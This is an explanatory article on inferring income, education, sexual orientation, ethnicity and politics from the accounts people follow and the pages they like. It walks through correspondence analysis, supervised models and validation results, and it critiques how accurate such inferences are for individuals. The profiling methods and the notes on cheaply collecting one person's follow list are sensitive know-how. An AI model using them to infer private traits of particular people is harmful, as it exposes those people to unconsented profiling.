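# Inferring socioeconomic status and other sensitive traits from social media follows and likes: accuracy, validity limits and privacy

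## How follows and likes can reveal traits people never stated

Researchers and companies use the accounts people follow on social media, and the pages and posts they like, to estimate traits they never stated, such as income, education, political views, personality or sexual orientation. People who share a trait tend to share some interests, so their follows and likes provide some information about the trait. How much information they provide, and whether it is enough to draw conclusions about one individual, depends on the trait, the data and the method.

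A *follow* is a subscription to an account. On X (called Twitter until 2023), the followed account's posts then appear in the follower's home timeline. Anyone can follow a public account without its approval, and the account need not follow back, according to X's *Following FAQs*. A person's list of follows therefore records that person's own choices, unlike a list of friends. A *like* is a click that marks approval of a page or post, and the platform stores it. Follows and likes are both *digital traces*, meaning records of behaviour that people leave by using an online service, as are searches and viewing times.

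Follows and likes appeal to analysts partly because even people who never post leave them. Cutler and Culotta (2017), in *Using online social networks to measure consumers' brand perception*, point out that on many platforms fewer than half of users write anything, and that fewer still write about any particular brand. Methods that use follows can therefore include many users whom methods that use posts would miss.

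### Disclosed, recorded and inferred

Dana, an invented user, follows a discount store, a newspaper and a sports league. Her profile gives her first name and city. These are *disclosed*, meaning that she stated them herself and could have left them out or made them up. Her three follows are *recorded*, meaning that the record is a by-product of choices she made to get coupons, news and match results.

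Now suppose an analyst looks at many other users whose incomes are known, finds that people with follows like Dana's mostly earn less than the median, and puts her in the lower half. That is an *inferred* trait, one that Dana never stated and that somebody estimated statistically from other data. It may be wrong, and her three follows wouldn't show the error, because the estimate describes people with similar follows. She might follow the store because she works in its head office or owns its shares.

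A user who writes "retired teacher" in a profile has disclosed an occupation, but for most users an analyst would have to infer it. In *A Method for Estimating Individual Socioeconomic Status of Twitter Users*, He and Tsvetkova (2022) note that Twitter never had a field for income or class, and that few of its users described their occupation accurately or at all. This lack of stated information is the main reason to infer status from follows.

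Platforms also infer traits about their users. X tells users that it infers their interests, age and gender, and that it uses the results for advertising, recommendations and timeline ranking. Users can view and change these inferences. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, states in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that its systems process information it has collected about a person, and about others, to work out that person's interests and preferences.

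### What socioeconomic status is

*Socioeconomic status*, or SES, is a person's social and economic position relative to others. It matters to social scientists because it is correlated with many other things, including health, political participation, the size of a person's social circle and their children's prospects.

There is still no agreed way to measure socioeconomic status (SES), some 150 years after Marx, Weber and Durkheim, according to He and Tsvetkova. Sociologists disagree about whether status is one thing or several, and about what belongs in it. In practice, many treat SES as shorthand for income, education and occupation. Some studies use only one of the three. Others combine them into a single score, as Duncan's Socioeconomic Index does, or sort people into classes by occupation.

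The disagreement affects how to interpret an estimate. Suppose a plumber left school at sixteen and earns well, while a part-time lecturer has a doctorate and earns little. The plumber ranks higher by income and the lecturer by education, and a combined score could put either one first depending on the weights. Any algorithm that assigns each of them a single number relies on some choice or weighting of these measures, often without its designers saying so. When someone presents an "SES score", it helps to know which measure it follows most closely.

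In *Distinction* (1979, English translation 1984), his book on taste and class, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a person's status in terms of several kinds of capital. *Economic capital* is money and property. *Cultural capital* is competence with the cultural goods a society values, such as knowing how to talk about a painting or which novels count. He added *social capital*, the network of contacts a person can call on.

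Bourdieu supported the argument with survey data on the French population of the 1960s, covering income, occupation and cultural activities such as reading, concerts and museum visits. He used a statistical technique that places people and activities on a common map, with those that tend to go together close to each other. He interpreted the first dimension of the map as the total amount of economic and cultural capital, and the second as the balance between the two. The plumber and the lecturer could have similar totals but opposite balances, a difference that a single scale of total capital would miss.

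### Why taste might track status

Bourdieu also offered an explanation for why taste and social position go together. Upbringing, schooling and surroundings give people a lasting sense of how to act and what to like, which he called *habitus*. People reveal it in their everyday preferences, mostly without intending to. Liking the right things also partly means rejecting what other groups like, which keeps the groups apart over time.

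The American economist Thorstein Veblen had made the related argument that people use goods and leisure to show others their standing, which he called *conspicuous consumption*. His argument covers purchases, so it extends easily to shops and brands, whereas Bourdieu's examples are museums and concerts.

He and Tsvetkova, who later built a status scale from the brands that Twitter users follow, apply both ideas to follows. They reason that following a shop or restaurant chain reflects what a person can afford as well as what they like, while following a newspaper, sports league or television show mainly reflects cultural interest. In Dana's case, following the discount store would reflect both money and taste, while following the newspaper and the league would mostly reflect taste.

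Evidence since Bourdieu has complicated this picture. In the United States, Peterson (1992) and Holt (1998) found that people of higher status tend to be *cultural omnivores*, with broad and eclectic tastes that may include both opera and wrestling. Berger and Ward (2010) and Eckhardt and colleagues (2015) studied *inconspicuous consumption*, in which people with more money and cultural capital often prefer subtle goods to showy ones, so a visible logo can point to someone who wants to look rich.

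He and Tsvetkova accept these findings but argue that two assumptions still hold: people express their status through their interests and purchases, and people of similar status have similar interests. The first seems safe enough, but the second is more doubtful than they allow. If high-status people like a bit of everything, their follows will overlap with everyone else's. Following an opera house would still suggest high status, since few others do it, but following a discount store or a sports league would suggest little, because high-status people follow those too. Dana mostly follows accounts of that kind.

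People also follow brands for reasons other than liking them. Earlier research cited by He and Tsvetkova found four main motives for following a brand on Twitter: discounts and other incentives, product information, contact with the brand or like-minded people, and attitudes towards the brand itself. Only the last is clearly a matter of taste. Cutler and Culotta give the example of a devoted environmentalist who follows polluting companies to keep up with their news. They still think a follow or like signals affinity most of the time, and their results support using follows in aggregate. They scored brands on qualities such as eco-friendliness, which they measured by how much a brand's followers overlapped with those of environmental groups, and the scores agreed closely with consumer surveys.

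But those scores describe brands. Each brand has hundreds of thousands of followers, so a few environmentalists following a polluter barely affect its score. An estimate about one person relies only on the accounts that person follows, and Dana follows three.

### Who can see follows and likes

The platform holds the fullest record of a user's follows and likes, including any lists the user hides from other people. *Privacy Policy* (2026), Too Long Didn't Read's archived copy of X's policy from July 2026, includes likes and the people a user follows among the data X collects. Meta also collects connections between accounts, the types of content people interact with and how they do so.

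What other people can see varies by platform, and the settings change often:

- **X.** Follow lists are open on ordinary accounts. There is no switch that hides only the list, according to Akdogan (2026), in *How to hide your following list on X (formerly Twitter)*, a guide from a company that sells a tool for trimming such lists. The one built-in option is to protect the whole account, which also restricts its posts to approved followers. Likes are different: since June 2024 only the person who liked a post and the post's author can see who liked it, as Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, describe.
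- **Instagram.** Here too the choice concerns the whole account. Almost anyone can see whom a public account follows, while a private account shows its list only to approved followers, according to iGeeksBlog's *I found the best way to make my Instagram Following list*, which dates from July 2026. An older copy of Instagram's own help text, on the website of the California Courts, gives the same rule for private accounts.
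- **Facebook.** Users can hide the list by itself. One setting covers both the people and the Pages (public profiles of businesses, public figures and causes) that a user follows, as Techlicious explained in early 2024, and its options run from "Public" to "Only me", according to Appuals' *How to See Who You Are Following on Facebook [Easy Guide]*. Page likes have a separate control. By Technipages' account, which carries no date, everyone can see them until the user changes it.
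- **TikTok and Bluesky.** As of 2025, TikTok let users restrict who could see their following list and the videos they had liked. Bluesky offered no such choice, because it runs on an open protocol that publishes follows and likes as public records. Either company may have changed this since.

Outside developers are a third group, between the platform and the casual visitor. They collect data through an *API*, an interface that lets one program request data from another. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes X's privacy policy, under which the company makes public information available to websites and apps through an API. Meta tells users that outside services they connect to their accounts can always access anything public on its products.

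According to X's developer guide, a developer with an approved app can request the list of accounts that a user follows. When Cutler and Culotta wrote in 2017, the data were free, though Twitter limited how fast anyone could collect them. X's *Changelog* records that the company removed follow data from its Basic and Pro subscriptions in June 2023. By July 2026, X was charging one cent for each entry in a list.

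At this price of one cent per account, reading the list of one person who follows 300 accounts costs $3, while collecting the complete follower list of one brand with three million followers costs $30,000. A large study needs such lists for many brands. Looking up one person is therefore now far cheaper than doing the research that could show whether such lookups are justified.

### Correlation and AUC

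Studies in this field mostly report their success as one of two numbers, and both are easy to misread.

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from -1, where one falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no consistent tendency, to 1, where they rise together perfectly. Suppose a method gives five people status scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their incomes, in the same order, are $30,000, $20,000, $50,000, $40,000 and $60,000. Higher scores mostly go with higher incomes, but two neighbouring pairs are reversed, so the correlation is 0.8.

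Of the two common correlation coefficients, *r* uses the values themselves and *rho* uses only their ranks. In the example, both equal 0.8. If the top earner made $600,000 instead of $60,000, *rho* would stay the same because the order of the incomes wouldn't change, but *r* would drop to about 0.73. Researchers often prefer *rho* for income because a few very large values can distort *r*.

Cases can differ widely even when two measures are highly correlated. Chuai and colleagues found an r of 0.853 between the likes and reposts that posts on X received, which is strong for social science. Yet in the same data, posts by accounts linked to the adult platform OnlyFans drew about ten likes per repost, while posts by accounts on a list of extremists drew between four and five. Squaring r gives a rough sense of how much of the variation in one measure the other accounts for, which is a quarter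 when r is 0.5.

For yes-or-no traits, *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. If two people with the trait score 0.9 and 0.6, and three people without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair one person from each group. The person with the trait scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

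The share of people the model labels correctly can differ from that 83%, because it depends on the cut-off chosen for assigning labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model in the example labels four of the five people correctly; with 0.65, it labels three correctly. The AUC is the same in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. People often confuse the two measures, and the wording of published results can encourage this. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), the best-known study of Facebook likes, reports that its model correctly distinguishes homosexual from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". The figure is an AUC, so each "case" is a pair of men, one from each group, whom the model has to tell apart.

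## Estimating status from the brands a person follows

Estimating Dana's status from her three follows requires first working out how follows and status are related across many users. Social scientists He and Tsvetkova of the London School of Economics did this for American brands on Twitter. Their study appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research*, online in 2023 and in an issue in 2025. Using only the brands each user followed, they scored 3,482,652 users on a single scale of socioeconomic status.

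He and Tsvetkova built the scale without knowing anyone's income, education or job. Some earlier researchers had started from users who named an occupation in their profile, which limited their samples to tens of thousands of people at most and may have over-represented people who tweet in an official capacity, such as journalists and politicians. He and Tsvetkova instead used *correspondence analysis*, a method that places users and accounts on common scales according to who follows what and needs no labelled examples. Political scientists had already used follows in a similar way. *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (Barberá, 2015) estimated users' political ideology from the political accounts they followed, and Barberá and several colleagues then adopted correspondence analysis for the same purpose.

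The brands came from six domains: television shows, sports, news outlets, restaurant chains, clothing and other specialist shops, and supermarkets together with department stores. He and Tsvetkova picked prominent names from Wikipedia lists, popularity ratings and press reports, and kept those with more than 10,000 Twitter followers. The final list had 339 brands. Almost 192 million accounts followed at least one brand on the initial list, but the study kept only users who seemed active, did not give a location outside the United States and followed at least five brands, which would have excluded Dana, who follows three.

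### How correspondence analysis works

A toy example with three users and four brands illustrates the procedure. User 1 follows brands a and b, user 2 follows b and c, and user 3 follows c and d. The analyst records these follows in a table with one row per user and one column per brand, entering 1 where the user follows the brand and 0 otherwise.

The first step is to turn the table into proportions. There are six follows in all, so each 1 becomes 1/6, or about 0.167. Each user accounts for a third of the follows. Brands a and d each have one follower and account for a sixth of the follows, while brands b and c each account for a third.

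Next, the analyst compares each cell with the value it would have if users picked brands regardless of taste, so that only the popularity of the brand and the activity of the user mattered. That expected value is the user's share of all follows multiplied by the brand's share. The *standardised residual* is the actual proportion minus the expected one, divided by the square root of the expected one:

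residual = (p − r × c) / √(r × c)

Here p is the proportion in the cell, r is the user's share and c is the brand's share. For user 1 and brand a, the expected value is 1/3 × 1/6, or 0.056, so the residual is (0.167 − 0.056) / 0.236, or 0.47. For user 1 and brand b, the same calculation gives only 0.17. User 1 follows both, but b is more popular, so following it is less distinctive. The full table of residuals looks like this:

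| | Brand a | Brand b | Brand c | Brand d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| User 2 | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.24 |
| User 3 | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The analyst then applies a *singular value decomposition*, a standard procedure that breaks a table into a sum of simpler patterns, called dimensions. Each dimension has one number for every user, one number for every brand, and a *singular value* for its overall strength. Multiplying a user's number, a brand's number and the singular value gives the dimension's contribution to the residual for that user and brand. The first dimension reproduces as much of the table as any single pattern can, the second reproduces as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The square of a singular value measures how much variation its dimension accounts for. The toy case has two dimensions, with singular values of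 0.87 and 0.50. Their squares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first dimension accounts for 75% of the variation.

The analyst gets positions on a scale by dividing each user's or brand's number by the square root of its share of all follows. On the first dimension, the three users score 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the four brands score 1.41, 0.71, −0.71 and −1.41. User 2 is in the middle because they share one brand with each of the others. This order comes entirely from the overlaps between follows. The second dimension separates user 2, at −1.41, from users 1 and 3, who both score 0.71. He and Tsvetkova used only the first dimension for their status scale.

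The analyst can place new users on the existing scale without repeating the analysis. The first step is to average the positions of the brands each new user follows. For a user who follows a and c, the average is (1.41 − 0.71) / 2, or 0.35. Dividing by the singular value, 0.87, gives a score of 0.41, which is comparable with the original users' scores. He and Tsvetkova's published projection formula omits this division, which shrinks all projected scores by the same factor but leaves their order unchanged.

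The sign of the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every position by −1 fits the table equally well, so the analyst has to decide which end to call high. The analyst also has to decide what the scale measures, because the mathematics is the same whether the axis is status, ideology or something else. The same positions would look like status if brand a were a discount chain and brand d an opera house, or like geography if a were a baseball team in Boston and d one in Los Angeles. *Estimating ideal points of British MPs through their social media followership* applies the technique to the followers of members of Parliament and treats the result as a left-right scale.

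He and Tsvetkova interpret the first dimension as status because they assume, following Bourdieu, that people mainly follow brands that suit their social position. If so, status should explain more of the variation in which brands people follow than anything else does, and the first dimension should capture it. But if age divided American brand followers more sharply, the first dimension would measure age, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it. The interpretation therefore depends on checks against outside data.

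### The scale for American brands

He and Tsvetkova first determined the axis using the 158,441 users who followed at least one brand in each of the six domains, together with the 303 brands that had at least 1,000 followers in this group. They then projected the remaining brands and users onto it. Fewer than 5% of the users therefore shaped the scale, and these users had unusually wide-ranging follows. The researchers standardised the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of −1 means one standard deviation below the average user in the sample. The scores do not measure income in dollars or education in years.

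Among the highlighted brands, discount chains such as Family Dollar and Dollar General score near the bottom. Pizza Hut, KFC, Burger King and Aldi score slightly higher, followed by McDonald's, Walmart and Home Depot, and then by Target, H&M and Gap. Brands with very broad appeal, including Nike, Starbucks, the NFL and the NBA, form a large cluster above the middle. Whole Foods, the exercise company Peloton, the television series *Mad Men*, and national newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* score near the top. The fitness chain SoulCycle has the highest score, 1.85.

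This order mostly matches what Americans would expect, but that is weak evidence that it reflects status, because the researchers checked whether the results made sense before projecting everyone else and used that check to arrive at their interpretation. The order also has oddities, such as the shoe maker Hush Puppies scoring lowest, at −2.95, below every discount chain on the list.

A user's score is essentially an average of brand positions, so people who follow very different brands can get similar scores. If Dana's discount store were Family Dollar, her newspaper *The New York Times* and her league the NFL, her follows would be near the bottom, near the top and somewhat above the middle of the scale, respectively. Her score would be somewhere around the middle, close to that of a person who follows three middling brands and has little else in common with her.

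### Checks against education, salary and income

A status score should agree with other measures of status, a property known as *convergent validity*. He and Tsvetkova tested this for brands, for job titles and for individual people, using rank correlations (rho):

| Comparison | Cases | rho |
|---|---|---|
| Brand score and share of audience with a high school diploma as highest qualification | 328 brands | −0.464 |
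| Brand score and share of audience with a bachelor's degree as highest qualification | 328 brands | 0.320 |
| Brand score and share of audience with a master's degree or higher | 328 brands | 0.444 |
| Median score of users with a job title and mean salary for that job | 50 job titles | 0.673 |
| Median score of users with a job title and occupational class (1 is highest) | 50 job titles | −0.640 |
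| Person's score and own education | 200 people | 0.269 |
| Person's score and own income | 182 people | 0.188 |

The brand figures come from Facebook's advertising system, which tells advertisers how many users of a given description they could reach. For each brand, the researchers looked up how many interested American users had each level of education. Brands with higher scores tended to have more educated audiences. As He and Tsvetkova acknowledge, being interested in a brand on Facebook differs from following it on Twitter. The two sites also have different users. These differences probably weaken the correlations, so moderate agreement across the two platforms is fairly good evidence that the brand scale is related to education.

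The researchers found 42,099 users whose profiles mentioned one of 50 job titles. They compared the median score for each title with the average American salary for that job, which gave the highest correlation in the study. This was somewhat weaker than the correlation between salary and occupational class, two standard measures of status, which was −0.840 across the same 50 titles. However, each median summarises many users, which cancels out much of the error in individual scores. Scores also varied widely among users with the same title, especially in lower-status jobs.

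Only the survey check compares each person's score with their own education and income. Guess and colleagues recruited 1,551 Americans from a YouGov panel for a study published in 2021, and 471 of them shared their Twitter data. Of those, 200 followed at least one of the 339 brands. These 200 reported their education on a six-step scale, and 182 of them also reported their income on a sixteen-step scale. The score had a correlation of 0.269 with education and 0.188 with income. Income and education had a correlation of 0.455 with each other in this group, which He and Tsvetkova call surprisingly low.

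Samples of this size leave a lot of uncertainty. By a standard approximation, the survey results are compatible with a correlation of about 0.13 to 0.40 for education and about 0.04 to 0.33 for income. Neither result is likely to be due to chance alone, but the true correlation with income could be close to zero.

One possible defence of the method is that many of these respondents followed too few brands. People in the main sample had to follow at least five, but those in the survey check needed to follow only one. When the researchers kept only respondents who followed at least three brands, the correlation with education rose to 0.344 (111 people). The correlation with income fell to 0.156 (102 people), which could be due to chance in so small a group. Having more follows to work from may therefore make the score a better guide to education, but there is no sign that it does so for income.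 He and Tsvetkova conclude that the method captures education better than income. That is plausible for a scale with newspapers near the top, although the gap between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

The authors say the measure works well for groups but needs refinement for individuals. *Socioeconomic inequality in daily behaviour and social interactions* (He, 2024) later used it to compare groups. It reports that higher-scoring Twitter users tend to have more social capital, and that high and low scorers mostly discuss similar topics but differ in their sentiments towards immigration. If the score mainly reflects education, these may be differences between more and less educated users rather than between rich and poor.

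### Whether the scale measures something else

A status score should also correlate only weakly with traits other than status, a property called *divergent validity*. This matters particularly here because the researchers had to label the axis themselves. An axis that mostly reflected age could still correlate somewhat with education, because age and education are related.

He and Tsvetkova went back to Facebook's advertising data two years after the first check, when 295 of the brands still had usable figures. The score had almost no correlation with the share of men (0.034) or women (−0.037) in a brand's audience, and only a weak one with the share living in cities (0.114). The score leaned towards younger audiences, as higher-scoring brands had somewhat more followers aged 25 to 34 (0.199) and somewhat fewer aged 55 to 64 (−0.224). These age correlations are about half the size of the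 strongest ones for education, so the scale fits education better than age.

The status score could have been picking up political ideology, since the method came from research on ideology and the brand list includes news outlets. Among 150,011 users, the score had a correlation of −0.114 with an ideology score from Barberá's method, meaning that users with higher status scores were slightly more liberal. With so many users, this figure is precise, and it is small enough to show that the two scales measure largely different things.

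The survey provides much weaker evidence. The score had no statistically significant association with age, gender, race or self-reported ideology among the 189 to 195 respondents with the necessary data, but the sample may have been too small to detect one. The score's correlation was 0.106 with age and 0.188 with income, and both estimates are too uncertain to show which correlation is stronger.

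In this sample, education and income were not significantly associated with any of those four traits either, even though income in the United States differs by age, gender and race. If the survey was too small or too unusual to detect these well-known differences, it could easily have missed similar ones in the status score. When He and Tsvetkova held the four traits constant in regressions, the score was still associated with both education and income. The link with status is therefore less likely to be only a by-product of age or race, but the regressions rely on the same small sample.

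### Free, idle and aspirational follows

He and Tsvetkova discuss several reasons why a follow might have little to do with status. One is that anyone can follow Whole Foods as easily as Aldi, whether or not they can afford to shop there. They reply that follows use up attention, because brand accounts post often and their posts crowd out others. The argument is reasonable, but none of their checks tests it. Follows may also take up less attention than He and Tsvetkova suggest where a platform ranks the feed, since users might see few posts from accounts they ignore.

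People may also follow a brand out of curiosity or by mistake. The authors accept this but argue from their validation results that status is still the dominant influence. The results support them for groups, because average scores would not correspond so well to the salaries of 50 occupations if most follows were idle. But the low correlations for individuals in the survey are consistent with many follows being idle or having other motives.

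One objection is that follows may be aspirational, reflecting the status people want instead of the status they have. The paper's first reply is that the accounts a user follows are not easily visible on a profile, so following is a poor way to impress others. This addresses showing off, but someone who dreams of owning a designer handbag may follow the designer just to look at the pictures.

Their second reply is stronger. Correspondence analysis positions a brand only by what else its followers follow, not by its price or prestige. If most followers of a luxury label only hope to buy it someday and otherwise follow discount stores, the label will be placed near the discount stores.

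A later study by the same researchers, *High Socioeconomic Status is Associated with Diverse Consumption* (He and Tsvetkova, 2025), shows why this is an advantage. It used mobile-phone location data on store visits in New York State in October 2019 to link 924 brands to the median household income of their visitors' neighbourhoods. Expensive brands generally drew visitors from richer neighbourhoods, but Gucci's visitors came from neighbourhoods with relatively low incomes, and those of the cheap supermarket Lidl came from neighbourhoods with relatively high ones. Assigning status by price would therefore misclassify both brands.

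Some visitors may only be window-shopping, and some from poor neighbourhoods may be well off. Still, the study supports the general point that price is an unreliable guide to who is interested in a brand.

The second reply supports the scores given to brands much better than those given to individuals. Whole Foods and the fashion label Valentino both drew most of their visitors from middle- and high-income neighbourhoods, but some came from poor ones. If their Twitter followers are similarly mixed, such brands will score high because most of their followers do, and the minority who follow them out of aspiration will get scores that are too high. He and Tsvetkova accept that differences in how people present themselves add noise to individual estimates. The size of this error is unknown, but they suggest that a larger survey linked to Twitter accounts could show how far the scores reflect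 desired status.

The store study is also relevant to cultural omnivores, whose follows may overlap with everyone else's. Visits from richer neighbourhoods covered a wider range of brands and price levels, with correlations of 0.292 and 0.358 between median income and two measures of this variety. He and Tsvetkova write that "cheap goods are for the poor and all goods are for the rich". Their data describe neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people, so they cannot tell whether each well-off person shops widely or whether well-off people have many different narrow tastes. If each person shops widely and the same is true of follows, a rich person who follows both Whole Foods and Walmart would get a middling score. The Twitter survey is some evidence against this concern, because the method was particularly good at identifying highly educated people with high incomes.

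The choice of brands is another weak point, and He and Tsvetkova acknowledge that it determines whether the analysis captures status at all. They left out musicians and artists, although music and art are central to cultural capital, because researchers still disagree about how tastes in them relate to status. Adding those accounts might sharpen the scale, or it might produce a first dimension that reflects something other than status, such as listeners' age. He and Tsvetkova leave this question to future research.

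Finally, they suggest that the weak results for individuals partly reflect natural limits on predicting human behaviour. They cite a large scientific collaboration from 2020 in which many teams predicted people's life outcomes poorly despite rich data and sophisticated methods. The comparison is limited because those teams were predicting how lives would turn out, whereas a person's current income is a fact that a payslip can confirm. If follows reveal little about income, the more likely reason is that people with similar incomes follow very different things.

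### Learning from the audiences of websites

When labelled users are scarce, researchers can also take labels from another source. In *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users from Website Traffic Data*, Culotta, Ravi and Cutler (2015) sampled 1,532 websites and collected estimates of each site's audience from Quantcast, an audience measurement company. The estimates covered gender, age, income, education, ethnicity and whether visitors had children. They then found Twitter accounts for 1,066 of the sites, assuming that a site's Twitter followers resemble its visitors.

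For each site, the researchers sampled 120 followers and listed up to 5,000 accounts that each of them followed. They then calculated the fraction of the site's followers who followed each of these accounts. If a site had two followers, and both followed account C but only one followed account D, C would get a value of 1 and D a value of 0.5. After dropping accounts that few people followed, they had values for 46,622.

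A regression model then gave each account a weight, so that the weighted sum of a site's values came as close as possible to Quantcast's figure for a trait such as the share of the site's audience with a college degree. Because there were far more accounts than websites, an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly by chance, so the researchers used a version that keeps weights small and sets many to zero. They fitted the model on four fifths of the sites, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every site had been in the test group. The average correlation between predictions and Quantcast's figures was 0.77. It was lowest for the share aged 35 to 44 (0.55) and highest for the shares of men and of African Americans (both 0.89).

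Culotta, Ravi and Cutler (2016) added political preference and the text of followers' tweets in an extended version, *Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data*. Follows alone gave an average correlation of 0.73, and tweets alone gave 0.79. With both together, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 for the four income brackets and from 0.64 to 0.78 for the three education levels.

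In this approach, researchers choose in advance what each model predicts, such as the share of an audience earning more than $150,000, so they do not have to work out afterwards what an axis measures. It also produces separate estimates for income and education, whereas He and Tsvetkova produce a single score. However, its labels are Quantcast's estimates for website audiences, so a high correlation shows that the model can reproduce those estimates.

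The accounts with the largest weights also show how easily such a model can confuse income with age. In the 2015 study, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Economist* and *The New York Times* were among the strongest indicators of incomes above $150,000. PlayStation, the gaming site IGN and the game developer Rockstar Games were among the five strongest indicators both of incomes below $50,000 and of being 18 to 24 years old. Young people tend to earn less, so this overlap makes sense across an audience, but the model could underestimate the income of a well-paid 45-year-old engineer who follows gaming accounts. Culotta and colleagues did not test whether the income estimates were independent of age.

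Culotta and colleagues tested the models on individuals, but only for traits they could label. In 2015 these were gender, which they inferred from first names, and ethnicity, which they judged from profiles, tweets and pictures. The 2016 study added political preference, using people who stated a party in their profile. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group. Using follows alone, the model scored 0.75 for gender, 0.60 for ethnicity and 0.80 for politics. With ten randomly chosen follows per user, it reached about 90% of the accuracy it had with 200. That finding should not be extended to Dana's income, because the researchers never checked income or education for individuals. Users rarely state either one, and the researchers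 left a survey that could check them to future work.

Barberá (2016), in *Less is more*, matched Twitter users to public voter records by name and location, then used the estimated market value of the home at each voter's address as a stand-in for income. This gave him about 159,000 users in three income groups. He trained a model on which of 61,659 prominent accounts each user followed, and tested it on users he had held back. It put 47.2% of them in the right income group, compared with 42.7% for always guessing the largest group. A model using the same kind of data predicted gender correctly 85.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for guessing.

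Barberá notes that home values are a rough measure of income, partly because he could not tell owners from renters. This must have made his model less accurate. But he had hundreds of times more people than the Twitter survey, with an individual label for each, and his model still did only slightly better than guessing. The weak link between follows and income in He and Tsvetkova's survey is therefore unlikely to be due only to correspondence analysis or their choice of brands.

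## Predicting traits from likes with labelled examples

Barberá's income model was *supervised*, meaning that he fitted it to people whose income he could label and then applied it to other people. Most research on Facebook likes uses the same approach. It requires data on both the likes and the trait of each person, usually for thousands of people.

### From likes to an estimate

Suppose an analyst knows the ages of five users and which of four pages they like. Two of the pages are about video games and two are about gardening. A 1 means that the user likes the page:

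| | Games 1 | Games 2 | Garden 1 | Garden 2 | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| User 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| User 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| User 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35 |

In real data, such a table has tens of thousands of columns, so an ordinary regression could fit the known ages by chance and then predict poorly for everyone else.

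The analyst therefore compresses the table first, again with a singular value decomposition. Studies of likes usually apply it directly to the ones and zeros, rather than to residuals as in correspondence analysis. In this example, two dimensions, or *components*, reproduce the whole table. Every page has a weight of 0.5 on the first component, so a user's score is half the number of pages they like. Gaming pages have a weight of 0.5 on the second component and gardening pages −0.5, so the score shows which topic the user prefers. Users 1 and 2 score 1 on both components, users 3 and 4 score 1 and −1, and user 5 scores 2 and 0.

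The regression then looks for the formula that comes closest to the known ages:

age = 31 + 2 × (first score) − 10 × (second score)

This gives estimated ages of 23 for users 1 and 2, 43 for users 3 and 4, and 35 for user 5. A new user who likes only one gaming page scores 0.5 on both components, so the model estimates an age of 27. For yes-or-no traits, analysts use *logistic regression*, which turns a similar weighted sum into the probability that a user has the trait.

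The formula was built to match ages the analyst already had, so it needs to be tested on people whose labels were not used in the fitting. If the newcomer turns out to be 34, the prediction is seven years off. Researchers usually run this test by *ten-fold cross-validation*, the same rotation that Culotta and colleagues used for websites, but with tenths of the sample instead of fifths. Each person's prediction then comes from a model fitted without that person's label.

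### The 2013 Facebook study

The best-known study using this method is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, by Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell of the University of Cambridge and Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research. Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook application through which volunteers took psychological tests and shared their profiles and likes. The sample covered 58,466 Americans and 55,814 different likes, with an average of about 170 likes per person.

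The researchers compressed the table to 100 components. They used only 30 for some traits because they had far fewer labels for those. For example, 766 volunteers had answered whether their parents stayed together until the volunteer was 21.

| Groups the model had to tell apart | AUC | Approximate share labelled correctly if the groups were equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| African American and white | 0.95 | 88% |
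| Men and women | 0.93 | 85% |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 0.88 | 80% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 | 77% |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 | 74% |
| Lesbian and heterosexual women | 0.75 | 68% |
| Parents separated and parents together | 0.60 | 57% |

The AUCs for relationship status and for use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes were between 0.65 and 0.73. For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual values. It was highest for age, at 0.75, and lowest for satisfaction with life, at 0.17. The correlation was 0.39 for intelligence and ranged from about 0.3 to 0.43 for the five personality traits.

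### Why "88% of cases" is misleading

An AUC is the percentage of pairs, each with one person who has the trait and one who doesn't, in which the model scores the person with the trait higher. Kosinski and colleagues describe their AUCs as percentages of people "correctly classified", but classifying a single person requires choosing a cut-off score and labelling everyone above it as having the trait.

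The last column of the table shows roughly how much this matters. It gives the share of people the model would label correctly at the best cut-off, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. An AUC of 0.88 then corresponds to about 80%. The two measures can differ much more when the groups are very different sizes. Only 4.3% of the men in the study had the label "homosexual", so a model that labelled every man heterosexual would be right about 96% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

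The phrasing has spread to other papers. *Toward Psychoinformatics* (2016) says that likes predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases". *Towards Automatic Personality Prediction Using Facebook Like Categories* (Bin Tareaf, Berger and colleagues, 2018), which used data on more than 738,000 users, similarly reports telling religious and non-religious people apart "in 83% of circumstances". Readers should check whether such a percentage refers to people or pairs of people.

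### Many weak clues

In the 2013 study, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay", so the model had to rely on popular pages that were only moderately informative, including "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Some of the best clues had no obvious connection to the trait. Liking "Curly Fries" or "Thunderstorms", for example, was among the strongest signs of high intelligence.

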